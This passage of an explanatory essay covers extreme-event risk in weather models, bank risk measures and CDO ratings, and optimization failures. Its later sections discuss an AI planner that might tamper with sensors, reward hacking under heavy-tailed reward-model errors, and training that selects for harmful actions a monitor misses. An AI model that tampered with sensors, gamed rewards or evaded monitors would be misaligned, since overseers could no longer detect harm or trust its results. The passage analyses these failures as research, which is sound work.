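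This narrows the gap for heat, and on most measures reverses it, but it doesn't contradict the storm experiment. A record July temperature in London may be ordinary elsewhere, so the training data can contain many similar events. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that learned models may still have trouble beyond their training data, and that their study tested only one variable in one year.

The same two learned models had more mixed results on tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested them on storms from 2025. WeatherNext 2 predicted storm locations better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 comparable storms, and WeatherGen did so for 78%. But both usually underestimated the strongest winds in the first days of a forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The learned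 models' storms were about as strong as those in their original training data, which also understate cyclone winds, even though developers had later trained the models further on sharper data.

### When physical equations extrapolate better

Physics-based models have an advantage when an unprecedented event results from processes they compute directly. The laws of motion are the same in a record storm as in an ordinary one, so these models don't need data from an earlier storm of that strength. This is probably why HRES remained fairly accurate when the weather broke records by large margins.

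The advantage shrinks when the outcome depends on parametrizations or other parts of the model tuned to past conditions. Physics-based weather models rely heavily on parametrizations near the ground. The statistical correction in the table cut the share of missed heat records from around 40% to 16% or less without changing any physical equation. Much of the error was therefore systematic, and forecasters could learn it from past forecasts.

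Models of the Atlantic circulation are much harder to check and correct. Weather forecasters can test their models against thousands of new records every year, but nobody has measured a collapse of the circulation. The circulation models solve physical equations for the large-scale flow, but its survival depends on mixing and eddies that they only approximate, and their salinity errors shift the threshold for collapse. In this case they share the weakness of the learned models, because observations constrain them mainly in states far from collapse.

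Combining the two approaches could help with storms. Weighting rare events more heavily in training doesn't help with events missing from the training data, so Sun and colleagues suggest adding stronger storms simulated by physics-based models. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2024) develops rare-event sampling methods that could produce such simulations with less computation. But a network trained on simulated extremes would also learn the errors of the model that produced them. For example, if that model puts the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in the wrong place, running more simulations will not correct it.

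## Financial risk measures and losses beyond the cut-off

Banks hold thousands of loans, bonds and derivatives, and their managers want to know how much they could lose. *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021) traces value at risk (VaR) to JP Morgan's answer when Dennis Weatherstone, then its chairman, asked how much the bank's trading portfolio could lose by the next day's close. VaR reduces the range of possible gains and losses to one number, the threshold where the worst cases begin. It doesn't measure how large the losses beyond that threshold could be.

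### Value at risk

Let $L$ be the loss over a fixed period, such as a day. The 95% VaR is the smallest amount that the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{95\%}=\min\{\ell : \Pr(L>\ell)\le 0.05\}.$$

An early definition of VaR is the "maximum potential change in value" with a given probability. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) describes the same number as the minimum loss in the worst cases. Both are defensible, but people can easily mistake a "maximum" for a limit on what they can lose.

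Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. If the possible loss were a million, the VaR would still be zero, so a VaR limit would not prevent a trader from buying the bond.

Suppose a second bond has the same odds and is independent of the first. The chance that at least one of them loses is $1-0.96^2$, or 7.84%. This is more than 5%, so the VaR of the pair is 100, although each bond has a VaR of zero. Acerbi and Tasche object that a regulator could not rely on such a measure. If two branches of a bank held one bond each, neither would need any capital, but the bank as a whole would need 100.

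The result depends on the cut-off. At 99%, each bond has a VaR of 100 and so does the pair, so the pair's VaR is less than the sum of the separate VaRs. The combined VaR also doesn't exceed the sum when losses are jointly normal. It does in the original example because each bond's possible loss is large and its probability falls just short of the cut-off used there.

### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, or whatever share one chooses. For one bond, these cases consist of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing:

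$$\mathrm{ES}_{95\%}=\frac{0.04\times100+0.01\times0}{0.05}=80 .$$

Both bonds lose together with probability 0.16%, for a total loss of 200. The other 4.84% of the worst cases are losses of 100:

$$\mathrm{ES}_{95\%}=\frac{0.0016\times200+0.0484\times100}{0.05}=103.2 .$$

The pair's expected shortfall is less than 160, the sum of the two bonds' separate expected shortfalls, as it should be if diversification reduces risk. If the possible loss on one bond were a million, its expected shortfall would be 800,000.

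Acerbi and Tasche average over exactly the worst 5% of the probability, as above. This matters when losses can take only a few values. Averaging all outcomes at least as bad as the VaR would give only 4 for one bond, because its VaR is zero and every outcome is included, but about 102 for the pair. That measure would therefore have the same fault as VaR.

They also note that a bank with a VaR system could switch to expected shortfall with almost no extra computation, because both are calculated from the same distribution of losses. Because the switch keeps that distribution, it cannot correct errors in it.

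### Normal distributions and 25-standard-deviation moves

RiskMetrics, a widely used method that grew out of JP Morgan's work, assumed that returns follow a normal distribution. Real returns have fatter tails, so extreme moves are more common than the method assumed. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets* tested the method on four years of daily prices for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. The normal assumption had little effect on the accuracy of the 95% VaR, which helps explain why users were satisfied, but it led the method to underestimate risk at higher confidence levels.

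A t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of fat tails, has the same pattern. The table gives each measure in standard deviations:

| Risk measure | Normal | Fat-tailed (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| 99% VaR | 2.33 | 2.65 |
| 99.9% VaR | 3.09 | 5.07 |
| 97.5% expected shortfall | 2.34 | 2.82 |

At 95%, the normal distribution looks slightly too cautious, so someone who checked only how often losses exceeded the 95% VaR would find no reason to worry about the tail.

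By August 2007, a large Goldman Sachs hedge fund had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often such losses would occur if losses were normally distributed. A five-standard-deviation loss would be expected on one trading day in about 14,000 years, and an eight-standard-deviation loss less than once in the history of the universe. A 25-standard-deviation loss would be expected about once in $10^{135}$ years.

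The sensible conclusion is that the model was wrong. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' rule to a similar excuse from 1998, when partners in the failed hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management called its loss a ten-standard-deviation event. Under a normal distribution, such a loss has a probability of about $8\times10^{-24}$ on any day. Under the t distribution in the table, the probability is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who favored the normal distribution by a billion to one before the loss should favor the t distribution by roughly ten billion to one after it.

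We can't tell from Viniar's remark which assumption had failed. Fat tails can raise the probability of a 25-standard-deviation loss by much more than the factor of $10^{100}$ that Dowd and colleagues consider when they dismiss fat tails as an excuse. They argue that even that increase would make no practical difference, but under the same t distribution such a loss comes about once in 2,000 years. Fat tails still can't explain several such losses in a row if the days are independent. A standard deviation estimated in a calm period could explain them. If the true value had risen tenfold, the losses would have been only 2.5 standard deviations, and even a normal distribution produces losses that large on about one day in 160.

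### Copulas and tail dependence

A bank also needs to know how likely its losses are to occur together. A copula is a function that joins separate loss distributions into a joint one. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the distributions of two losses, their joint distribution is

$$F(x,y)=C\bigl(F_1(x),F_2(y)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the copula. It works on percentiles: $F_1$ and $F_2$ convert each loss to its rank among possible losses, and $C$ gives the joint probabilities of the ranks. A modeler can therefore choose how each asset behaves alone and, separately, how the assets move together.

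The Gaussian copula takes its pattern of ranks from correlated normal variables. The t copula takes it from correlated t variables, which share a random scale factor that can make them all extreme at once. The difference shows up in their tail dependence. This is the chance that one loss is among its worst outcomes, given that the other is, as "worst" comes to mean an ever smaller share $u$:

$$\lambda=\lim_{u\to0}\Pr(\text{loss 2 in its worst } u \mid \text{loss 1 in its worst } u).$$

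For the Gaussian copula, $\lambda$ is zero at any correlation below 1. For a t copula with $\nu$ degrees of freedom and correlation $\rho$, it is

$$\lambda=2\,t_{\nu+1}\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{(\nu+1)(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}}\right),$$

where $t_{\nu+1}$ is the cumulative t distribution with $\nu+1$ degrees of freedom. With $\nu=4$ and $\rho=0.5$, this gives about 0.25. The probabilities before the limit are more useful in practice:

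| Worst share, $u$ | Gaussian copula, $\rho=0.5$ | t copula, $\rho=0.5$, $\nu=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0 | 25% |

Even with zero tail dependence, the Gaussian copula makes a joint loss at the 1% level 13 times as likely as it would be under independence. The Gaussian and t copulas differ more as losses get rarer, but there are also fewer data to distinguish them. In 1,000 trading days, or about four years, the expected number of days with both losses in their worst 1% is one under the Gaussian copula and three under the t copula.

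### Correlation assumptions in mortgage securities

In 2000, David Li proposed using a Gaussian copula to link the times at which different borrowers default, and it became a standard tool for pricing credit derivatives. Traders often ran the model backward to find the correlation that matched a market price. Because a correlation obtained this way is derived from the price, it can't serve as an independent check on that price.

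Rating agencies faced the same problem with collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank created a CDO by pooling many securities, often backed by home loans, and selling claims on the pool that ranked in order of priority. Senior investors lost money only after losses had wiped out all the claims below theirs, so their safety depended on how many of the securities might default together.

Witt (2010) explains how this worked at the rating agency Moody's, where he had been a managing director, in *Statement of Gary Witt*. A pool might hold 100 bonds worth $1 million each, with a senior claim of $70 million. Each bond has a 5% chance of defaulting, and a bond that defaults loses all its value. The senior investors lose money if more than 30 bonds default. The chance of that is about 1 in $10^{16}$ if the bonds default independently, but 1 in 20 if they always default together.

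Moody's older method replaced the pool with a smaller number of larger, independent bonds, and that number was called the diversity score. With a score of 10, the senior investors lose money if more than three of the ten bonds default, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. With a score of 20, the probability of a loss falls to about 1 in 30,000, which was low enough for a top rating. The score came from assumptions about correlation, and Witt told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US body that investigated the crisis, that Moody's "made them up." Moody's had seen very few defaults from which to estimate correlations, so it asked its analysts how closely related they thought the various types of security were.

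Moody's adopted the Gaussian copula in June 2005, when other agencies and investment banks were already moving to it. It assumed a correlation of 27% between two subprime mortgage securities issued a year apart, and 4% between a subprime and a prime one. The table applies these two correlations to a very large pool of bonds like Witt's and gives the chance that more than 30% of them default:

| Correlation | Gaussian copula | t copula, $\nu=4$ |
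|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 90 |
| 27% | 1 in 94 | 1 in 30 |

Each bond has a 5% chance of default in all four cases, so records of individual defaults could not distinguish between them. The correlation matters a great deal under the Gaussian copula. The choice of copula matters most when the correlation is low, because the t copula's common shock can make many bonds default at once even then.

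The new correlations were based on more data than the old ones, but according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the data came from a period when house prices were rising and few borrowers were behind on their payments. As with the weather models trained without strong storms, the data left out the conditions in which the estimates would matter most. Moody's then used judgment to adjust the estimates, for instance by raising the correlation for securities from the same region.

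It is less clear that the Gaussian copula itself was to blame. Witt had worried about its thin tails, especially for CDOs made of highly rated securities, and had proposed another method. But he considered the copula an improvement on the older method for concentrated pools. In one example with lower-rated securities and a 21% cushion against losses, the copula gave senior investors an expected loss of 0.0113%, compared with 0.0050% under the older method. CDOs of this lower-rated kind went on to perform worst. In hindsight, Witt thinks the correlations should have been higher, but that the historical data would not have justified raising them. He was defending a group he had helped to run, but the comparison supports his view of the copula for that type of CDO.

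### Bad data, incentives and leverage

Some of the losses would have occurred even with a perfect copula. Moody's took each security's default probability from its own earlier rating and did not examine the underlying loans, whose quality was falling. In Witt's example, ten bonds are independent and there is no mistake about correlation, yet raising each bond's default probability from 5% to 20% raises the senior investors' chance of loss from 0.1% to 12%.

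The agencies also didn't always follow their models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* examined 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and found that the direct output of an agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the agency gave. Judgment seems to have made these ratings less accurate, although the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission complained that models had replaced judgment in too many instances.

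The companies that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies, so an agency that tightened its standards could lose business. Witt recalls that when Moody's became stricter about commercial mortgage securities at the start of the crisis, its share of that market fell from about 75% to 25%. This gives an agency a reason to avoid a more cautious model even if its analysts believe the model is right.

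Leverage determined how much damage a given loss did. A firm with $30 of assets for every $1 of its own capital is insolvent once its assets lose a little over 3%. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms had extraordinarily thin capital and depended on loans they had to renew every night. Synthetic CDOs, which were bets on mortgage securities that other people owned, also let many investors lose money on the same bond.

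The inquiry attributed the crisis to human action and inaction rather than to "computer models gone haywire." The model errors still mattered because they made the senior claims look safe enough to hold with so little capital.

### The Basel change

Regulators responded in part by changing the risk measure. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards for national authorities to adopt, agreed on new market risk rules in 2016 and revised them in 2019. Banks that use their own models must now calculate a 97.5% expected shortfall instead of a 99% VaR. For normally distributed losses, the two are almost identical, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. For the fat-tailed distribution above, expected shortfall is about 7% higher than VaR, so the change raises required capital noticeably only when a bank's model includes a fat tail.

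Countries have been slow to apply the rules. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes the position in June 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Status |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan | Already applied |
| European Union | From January 2027, with temporary relief until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Standard formula expected from 2027, banks' own models from 2028 |
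| United States | New proposal in March 2026, no starting date |

Even where the rules apply, few banks use the new measure to calculate their capital requirements, because they can use a standard formula instead. Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the formula, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the European relief has done little to change this. *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) found in November that risk managers expect further reform to increase the measure's use only slightly.

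One obstacle is a rule that makes a bank hold extra capital for a risk if it cannot find enough real prices for something that affects its portfolio. The rule is reasonable because a model is least trustworthy where trades are rare, but the extra capital has turned out larger than expected. The European relief reduces the number of prices a bank needs. It also requires banks' own default models to match the standard formula by setting the probability of a government default to zero, which treats a rare and very damaging event as impossible.

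### Estimating and testing a tail average

The main technical objection to expected shortfall is that it is harder to estimate than VaR. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% is about six days, and a single extreme loss can dominate their average. With 1,000 independent days from the fat-tailed distribution above, the typical estimation error at the 97.5% level is about 7% for VaR and 10% for expected shortfall.

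However, the 99% VaR that Basel replaced also has a typical error of about 10%, and for normally distributed losses the new measure is slightly easier to estimate. The objection becomes serious with heavier tails. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, the average converges very slowly as a bank collects more years of data.

Checking the forecasts afterward, called backtesting, is more difficult. For VaR, a bank can count the days on which its loss exceeded the forecast. A correct 99% VaR should produce two or three such days a year. Expected shortfall has no equally simple check, because nobody observes an average on a single day. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule for expected shortfall alone reliably gives the correct forecast the best expected score. Later work found rules that score it together with VaR, but Brehmer and Strokorb proved that even good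 scores are weak evidence about the far tail.

Basel's backtests still count how often losses exceed VaR, so they can detect a model that puts the cut-off in the wrong place. But a model that badly understates the size of losses beyond the cut-off can pass.

### Stress tests

A stress test avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a loss is. The bank or its regulator specifies a scenario, such as a 30% fall in house prices, and calculates what the bank would lose. Suppose that 40 of the 100 bonds in Witt's pool default. The loss is $40 million, which uses up the $30 million cushion and costs the senior investors $10 million. This calculation doesn't require a copula, and it shows the danger even to someone who thinks the scenario very unlikely.

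Stress tests can also lead directly to action. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against a deeper recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital.

A stress test helps only if somebody takes the scenario seriously. Witt says that Moody's and almost everyone else in the market assumed house prices would not fall sharply nationwide, because they had not done so since the Great Depression. Calculating the losses also requires a model, which may rely on relationships from calmer times. A test that covered falling house prices but not the withdrawal of overnight loans would have missed much of what happened in 2008.

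Some regulators require reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes it has failed and works back to the events that could have caused the failure. This makes it harder to leave out a scenario just because it seems improbable. But the tests can't reveal a cause of failure that depends on something the bank doesn't track, such as how many other firms would have to sell the same assets at the same time.

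## Why optimization drives failures into what a summary leaves out

A description can be expected to be less accurate for dangerous states than for others, for three reasons. People repair the failures they can see, which leaves the ones they can't. Extreme states often do far more harm than ordinary ones, and data on them are scarce. Finally, selecting for a good result on a summary also selects for cases where the summary is wrong. This selection can make hidden failures more common, whereas repair only makes them a larger share of the failures that remain.

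### Repairs and extreme states

Suppose a new machine has 1,000 faults, of which 900 show up on its instruments and 100 don't. Engineers fix 95% of the visible ones, leaving 45 visible faults and 100 hidden ones. Nobody has added a hidden fault, and the machine is much safer than before, but hidden faults now make up 69% of the total, up from 10%.

Tests also miss many rare faults, so these go unrepaired too.

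Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that systems optimized to withstand particular hazards become hypersensitive to hazards nobody planned for. The standard example is a forest whose owner places firebreaks to save as much timber as possible. Firebreaks use up land, so the owner concentrates them where sparks are common. This leaves the largest unbroken stands of trees where fires seldom start. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* notes that such a forest usually yields well but can do much worse if the pattern of sparks changes.

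A fire in one of those large stands also destroys more trees. Harm often grows faster than its cause. For example, a levee keeps a town dry until the river rises slightly above it, and then the whole town can flood. A bank can cover many small losses from its profits, but a single loss larger than its capital makes it insolvent. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* recommends designs that avoid total ruin by limiting the largest losses.

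Some summaries also hide extreme states by stopping short of them, as value at risk (VaR) does.

### A losing strategy that passes a VaR limit

Consider a trading strategy that gains 1 on 99.4% of days and loses 200 on the other 0.6%. Selling insurance against a rare event has roughly this pattern. The average daily result is

$$0.994\times 1-0.006\times 200=-0.206 .$$

The strategy loses money, but its 99% VaR shows no loss because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Its 97.5% expected shortfall is about 47, which would reveal the problem if the bank's model included the rare loss.

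Suppose a firm ranks 1,000 traders by their profits over 100 days. A hundred of them use this strategy. The other 900 use a sound one that gains 0.1 a day on average, with normally distributed daily results and a standard deviation of 2. About 55 of the hundred will have had no loss and will each be up by 100. A trader with the sound strategy would need a result 4.5 standard deviations above average to match that, so traders using the losing strategy will almost certainly take the top 55 or so places. Their strategy also looks safer, since the sound one has a 99% VaR of about 4.6. A firm that promotes people who combine high profits with low VaR will therefore favor the losing strategy, even if nobody is dishonest.

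### Investors who obey the limit

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) showed that a VaR limit can have a similar effect on an investor who isn't trying to get around it. The investor chooses the portfolio they most prefer among those that keep their final wealth above a floor with a given probability, such as 99%.

In a small example, an investor has 100 to spend on claims tied to three possible states of the economy. Each claim pays 1 if its state occurs. The investor has logarithmic utility, so without a limit they spend on each state in proportion to its probability, including 80 on the state with an 80% chance. The limit requires wealth of at least 90 with 99% probability.

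| State | Probability | Price of a claim paying 1 | Wealth without a limit | Wealth with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 0.64 | 125 | 112 |
| Bad | 19% | 0.304 | 62.5 | 90 |
| Worst | 1% | 0.056 | 17.9 | 16.0 |

The investor has to raise their wealth in the bad state to 90, and pays for this by giving up some wealth in the other two. This leaves them with less in the worst state than they would have had with no limit. The worst state is the natural one to leave uninsured because it is the most expensive to insure relative to its probability.

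Basak and Shapiro prove this for a general class of preferences. The investor insures against moderate losses and leaves the worst states uninsured, up to exactly the probability that the limit allows. The investor's preferences and wealth don't affect which states are left uninsured. Basak and Shapiro point out that the limit can therefore increase the large losses that threaten solvency, which people adopted VaR to prevent. They propose limiting the expected loss instead, which makes losses smaller than they would be with no limit.

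Their result depends on how prices move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that when prices can jump, the investor insures more fully and the problem is less severe. The effect on markets as a whole is disputed. Basak and Shapiro found that VaR limits make falling markets more volatile, while Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that the limits usually reduce volatility but have undesirable effects in some cases.

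### The Fermat test and the number 561

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses an example from arithmetic to show how a search can defeat a very accurate test. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the Fermat test, which checks whether a number $n$ is prime. The tester picks a random $a$ smaller than $n$ and checks whether

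$$a^n\equiv a \pmod n,$$

that is, whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most composite numbers fail, and trying a second $a$ catches most of the rest. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every $a$.

The smallest is $561=3\times11\times17$. If a prime $p$ does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. For the three factors of 561, $p-1$ is 2, 10 and 16, and each of these divides 560. So $a^{560}$ also leaves remainder 1, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If $p$ does divide $a$, then $a^{561}$ and $a$ both leave remainder 0. The condition therefore holds for all three factors, and so for 561.

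Random testing would almost never reveal this. *Advances in Tabulating Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster, 2024) counts 49,679,870 Carmichael numbers below $10^{22}$, or about one in every 200 trillion integers. Primes in that range outnumber them about 4 trillion to one. Someone who checked a billion random numbers in the range would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding a Carmichael number.

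But suppose someone wants a prime larger than 3 that is also triangular (a sum $1+2+\dots+k$), so they look for triangular numbers that pass the Fermat test for every $a$. The first one they find is 561, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 33. No triangular number larger than 3 is prime, because $k(k+1)/2$ always factors when $k$ is greater than 2. So every number this search returns is composite, even though the test is almost perfect on random numbers.

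For a property $P$, the odds that a number which passes for every $a$ is a Carmichael number change as follows:

$$\text{odds after the search}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\Pr(P\mid\text{Carmichael})}{\Pr(P\mid\text{prime})}.$$

The test's record on random numbers determines only the first factor. The search does no harm if $P$ is equally common in both groups, but if $P$ is very rare among primes, the second factor can outweigh odds of one in 4 trillion.

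ARC worries about an AI system that searches for plans whose predicted sensor readings look good. Readings normally look good because things are going well, but they would also look good if the plan tampered with the sensors. If tampering is easier than achieving the real goal, the search may find a plan that tampers. Making the sensors harder to fool helps, but ARC warns that a system may then work well for a long time before it fails abruptly.

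The Rabin-Miller test improves on the Fermat test for primes by also checking square roots of 1. For example, $67^2=4489=8\times561+1$, so 67 is a square root of 1 when we keep only remainders after dividing by 561. A prime has only two such roots, $1$ and $-1$, so 561 can't be prime. ARC knows of no case where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result with no known efficient way to tell them apart. However, it sees no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically, and its author guesses there is only about a 20% chance that a general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

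### Extremal Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In "regressional" Goodhart, a measure equals the true goal plus random noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for high noise. If goal and noise are normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option that scores 4 is worth only 2 on average, but options with higher scores are still better on average.

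In "extremal" Goodhart, selection pushes the system into states where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. One cause is an overly simple model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns that longer answers are better. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer of $w$ words has quality $w-w^2/1000$. A straight line fitted to answers of 50 to 150 words predicts their quality to within 2 points. For a 900-word answer, the same line predicts about 729, but the true quality is 90, the same as for 100 words. Someone who selects the answer with the highest predicted quality will therefore favor very long answers, for which the prediction is far too high.

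The other cause is a change of regime, where the relationship itself is different at the extreme. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as especially worrying because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

A measure can also leave something out entirely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if an optimizer increases a score based on only some of the things people value, and the process settles down, the valued things it omits all end up at their minimum. The theorem assumes that these things compete for limited resources. If a workshop has 100 hours to divide between production and safety checks, and its score counts only production, each hour moved from safety checks to production raises the score. Removing a feature that used none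 of those hours would not raise the score.

### Heavy-tailed errors in a reward

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model makes mistakes, so its score $U$ is the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. To limit the damage, developers usually add a penalty for departing from the original model $\pi_0$, and choose the new model $\pi$ to maximize

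$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the relative entropy, or KL divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that whether this works depends on the tail of the error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

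$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{sx}\,\Pr(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every } s>0 .$$

If the scores of the original model's answers are heavy-tailed, there is a new model with an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a score above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score. The table shows the KL divergence for $c=10$ when the original probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is $e^{-t}$, which is not:

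| Threshold $t$ | New share of scores above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears as the threshold rises, while the gain in average score stays at about 15. The new model answers almost exactly as before, but one answer in 100,000 has an enormous score. If the true value has a light tail, such a small change cannot raise its average much, so the enormous scores must come from errors, and the new model is no better than the original. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart."

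The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would increase both the reward and the KL divergence, so real improvement remains possible. Capping the reward would also prevent the problem, but it can create another. For example, a trading program with capped rewards is penalized no more for a huge loss than for a large one.

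### Which assumptions make optimization safe

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit. A light-tailed error is unlikely to produce an extreme score on its own, so the highest-scoring answers tend to have high true value too.

Independence is essential here. In one of their counterexamples, the true value $V$ follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when $V$ is between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. It is light-tailed and zero on average for every $V$. But almost all extreme scores come from the region with errors, so selecting for them never raises the average of $V$ above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, but either way the gain stops.)

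Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that true quality falls when optimization goes too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that reward models' errors in practice depend on true quality.

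### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and concluded that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found that it can. They studied best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of answers at quantile $u$ of the scores. The average value of the selected answer is

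$$V_N=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

With $N=64$, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores, so the reward model's accuracy on the other 99% matters much less. If the true value is bounded and errors are independent of it, increasing $N$ keeps helping when errors are normally distributed, but when they are heavy-tailed, the selected answers eventually become no better than average. If errors are largest for bad answers, even normally distributed errors can make the selected answers worse than random ones.

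Gui and colleagues also prove a limit on what testing can show. Suppose the reward model is wrong only about the top 0.01% of scores. This can change the average true value by at most 0.6% of its range at $N=64$, but by up to 63% at $N=10{,}000$. A developer who tests with a small $N$ and then uses a much larger one could therefore see a large drop in true value that the tests gave no sign of.

Failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, and the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing code. One of the six used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, the same size as the one whose scores had looked light-tailed. Using it to select the best of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points. An average did give a useful warning here, because the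 conventional measure of how often the reward model ranks a correct answer above a wrong one predicted where limiting $N$ would help about as well as their new tail measure did.

The KL penalty has also had mixed results. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training against an ordinary reward model worked much better with the penalty than without it. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a model on legal reasoning, the reward rose between training steps 15 and 45 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence stayed below 0.01 over those steps, so the penalty would have given little warning. This shows that a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that heavy-tailed errors caused the drop in accuracy.

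Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. For the two heavy-tailed changes in the table above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 11.5 and 18.4, so it grows as the KL divergence approaches zero. Common reward models appear to have light tails, so the researchers made the tails heavy by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and keeping their signs, which preserves their order. With the KL penalty, quality as judged by a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalty, it typically rose and leveled off. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the experiment shows that the remedy can work but doesn't show that current systems need it.

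Developers can also retrain the reward model on new human judgments of the answers it now scores highly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Selecting against a monitor

The same reasoning applies when developers train an AI system to avoid triggering a monitor. Suppose the monitor flags 99 of every 100 harmful actions, and training removes only the flagged ones. Harmful actions fall by 99%, but the monitor misses all those that remain, so its conditional error rises from 1% to 100%. If the remaining harmful actions help the system score well on its task, further training can make them more common without triggering the monitor.

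How much this matters depends on whether avoiding harm is easier to learn than avoiding detection. Developers can get some evidence about this by keeping a second monitor that they never use in training. The second monitor helps only if its blind spots differ from the first one's, and it becomes less useful each time developers use its results to choose which version of the system to keep.

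## Sudden changes in language models and groups of agents

A language model sometimes seems to gain an ability, or a kind of misbehavior, all at once. Researchers often call such changes phase transitions, after the abrupt changes in magnets and other materials. Whether a change looks sudden depends partly on how people measure it. A score can jump even though the model is improving gradually. Averaging can also hide abrupt changes in parts of the model's behavior.

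### Jumps that come from the metric

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a task requires 50 correct tokens and errors are independent. The chance of getting everything right is then the per-token accuracy raised to the 50th power:

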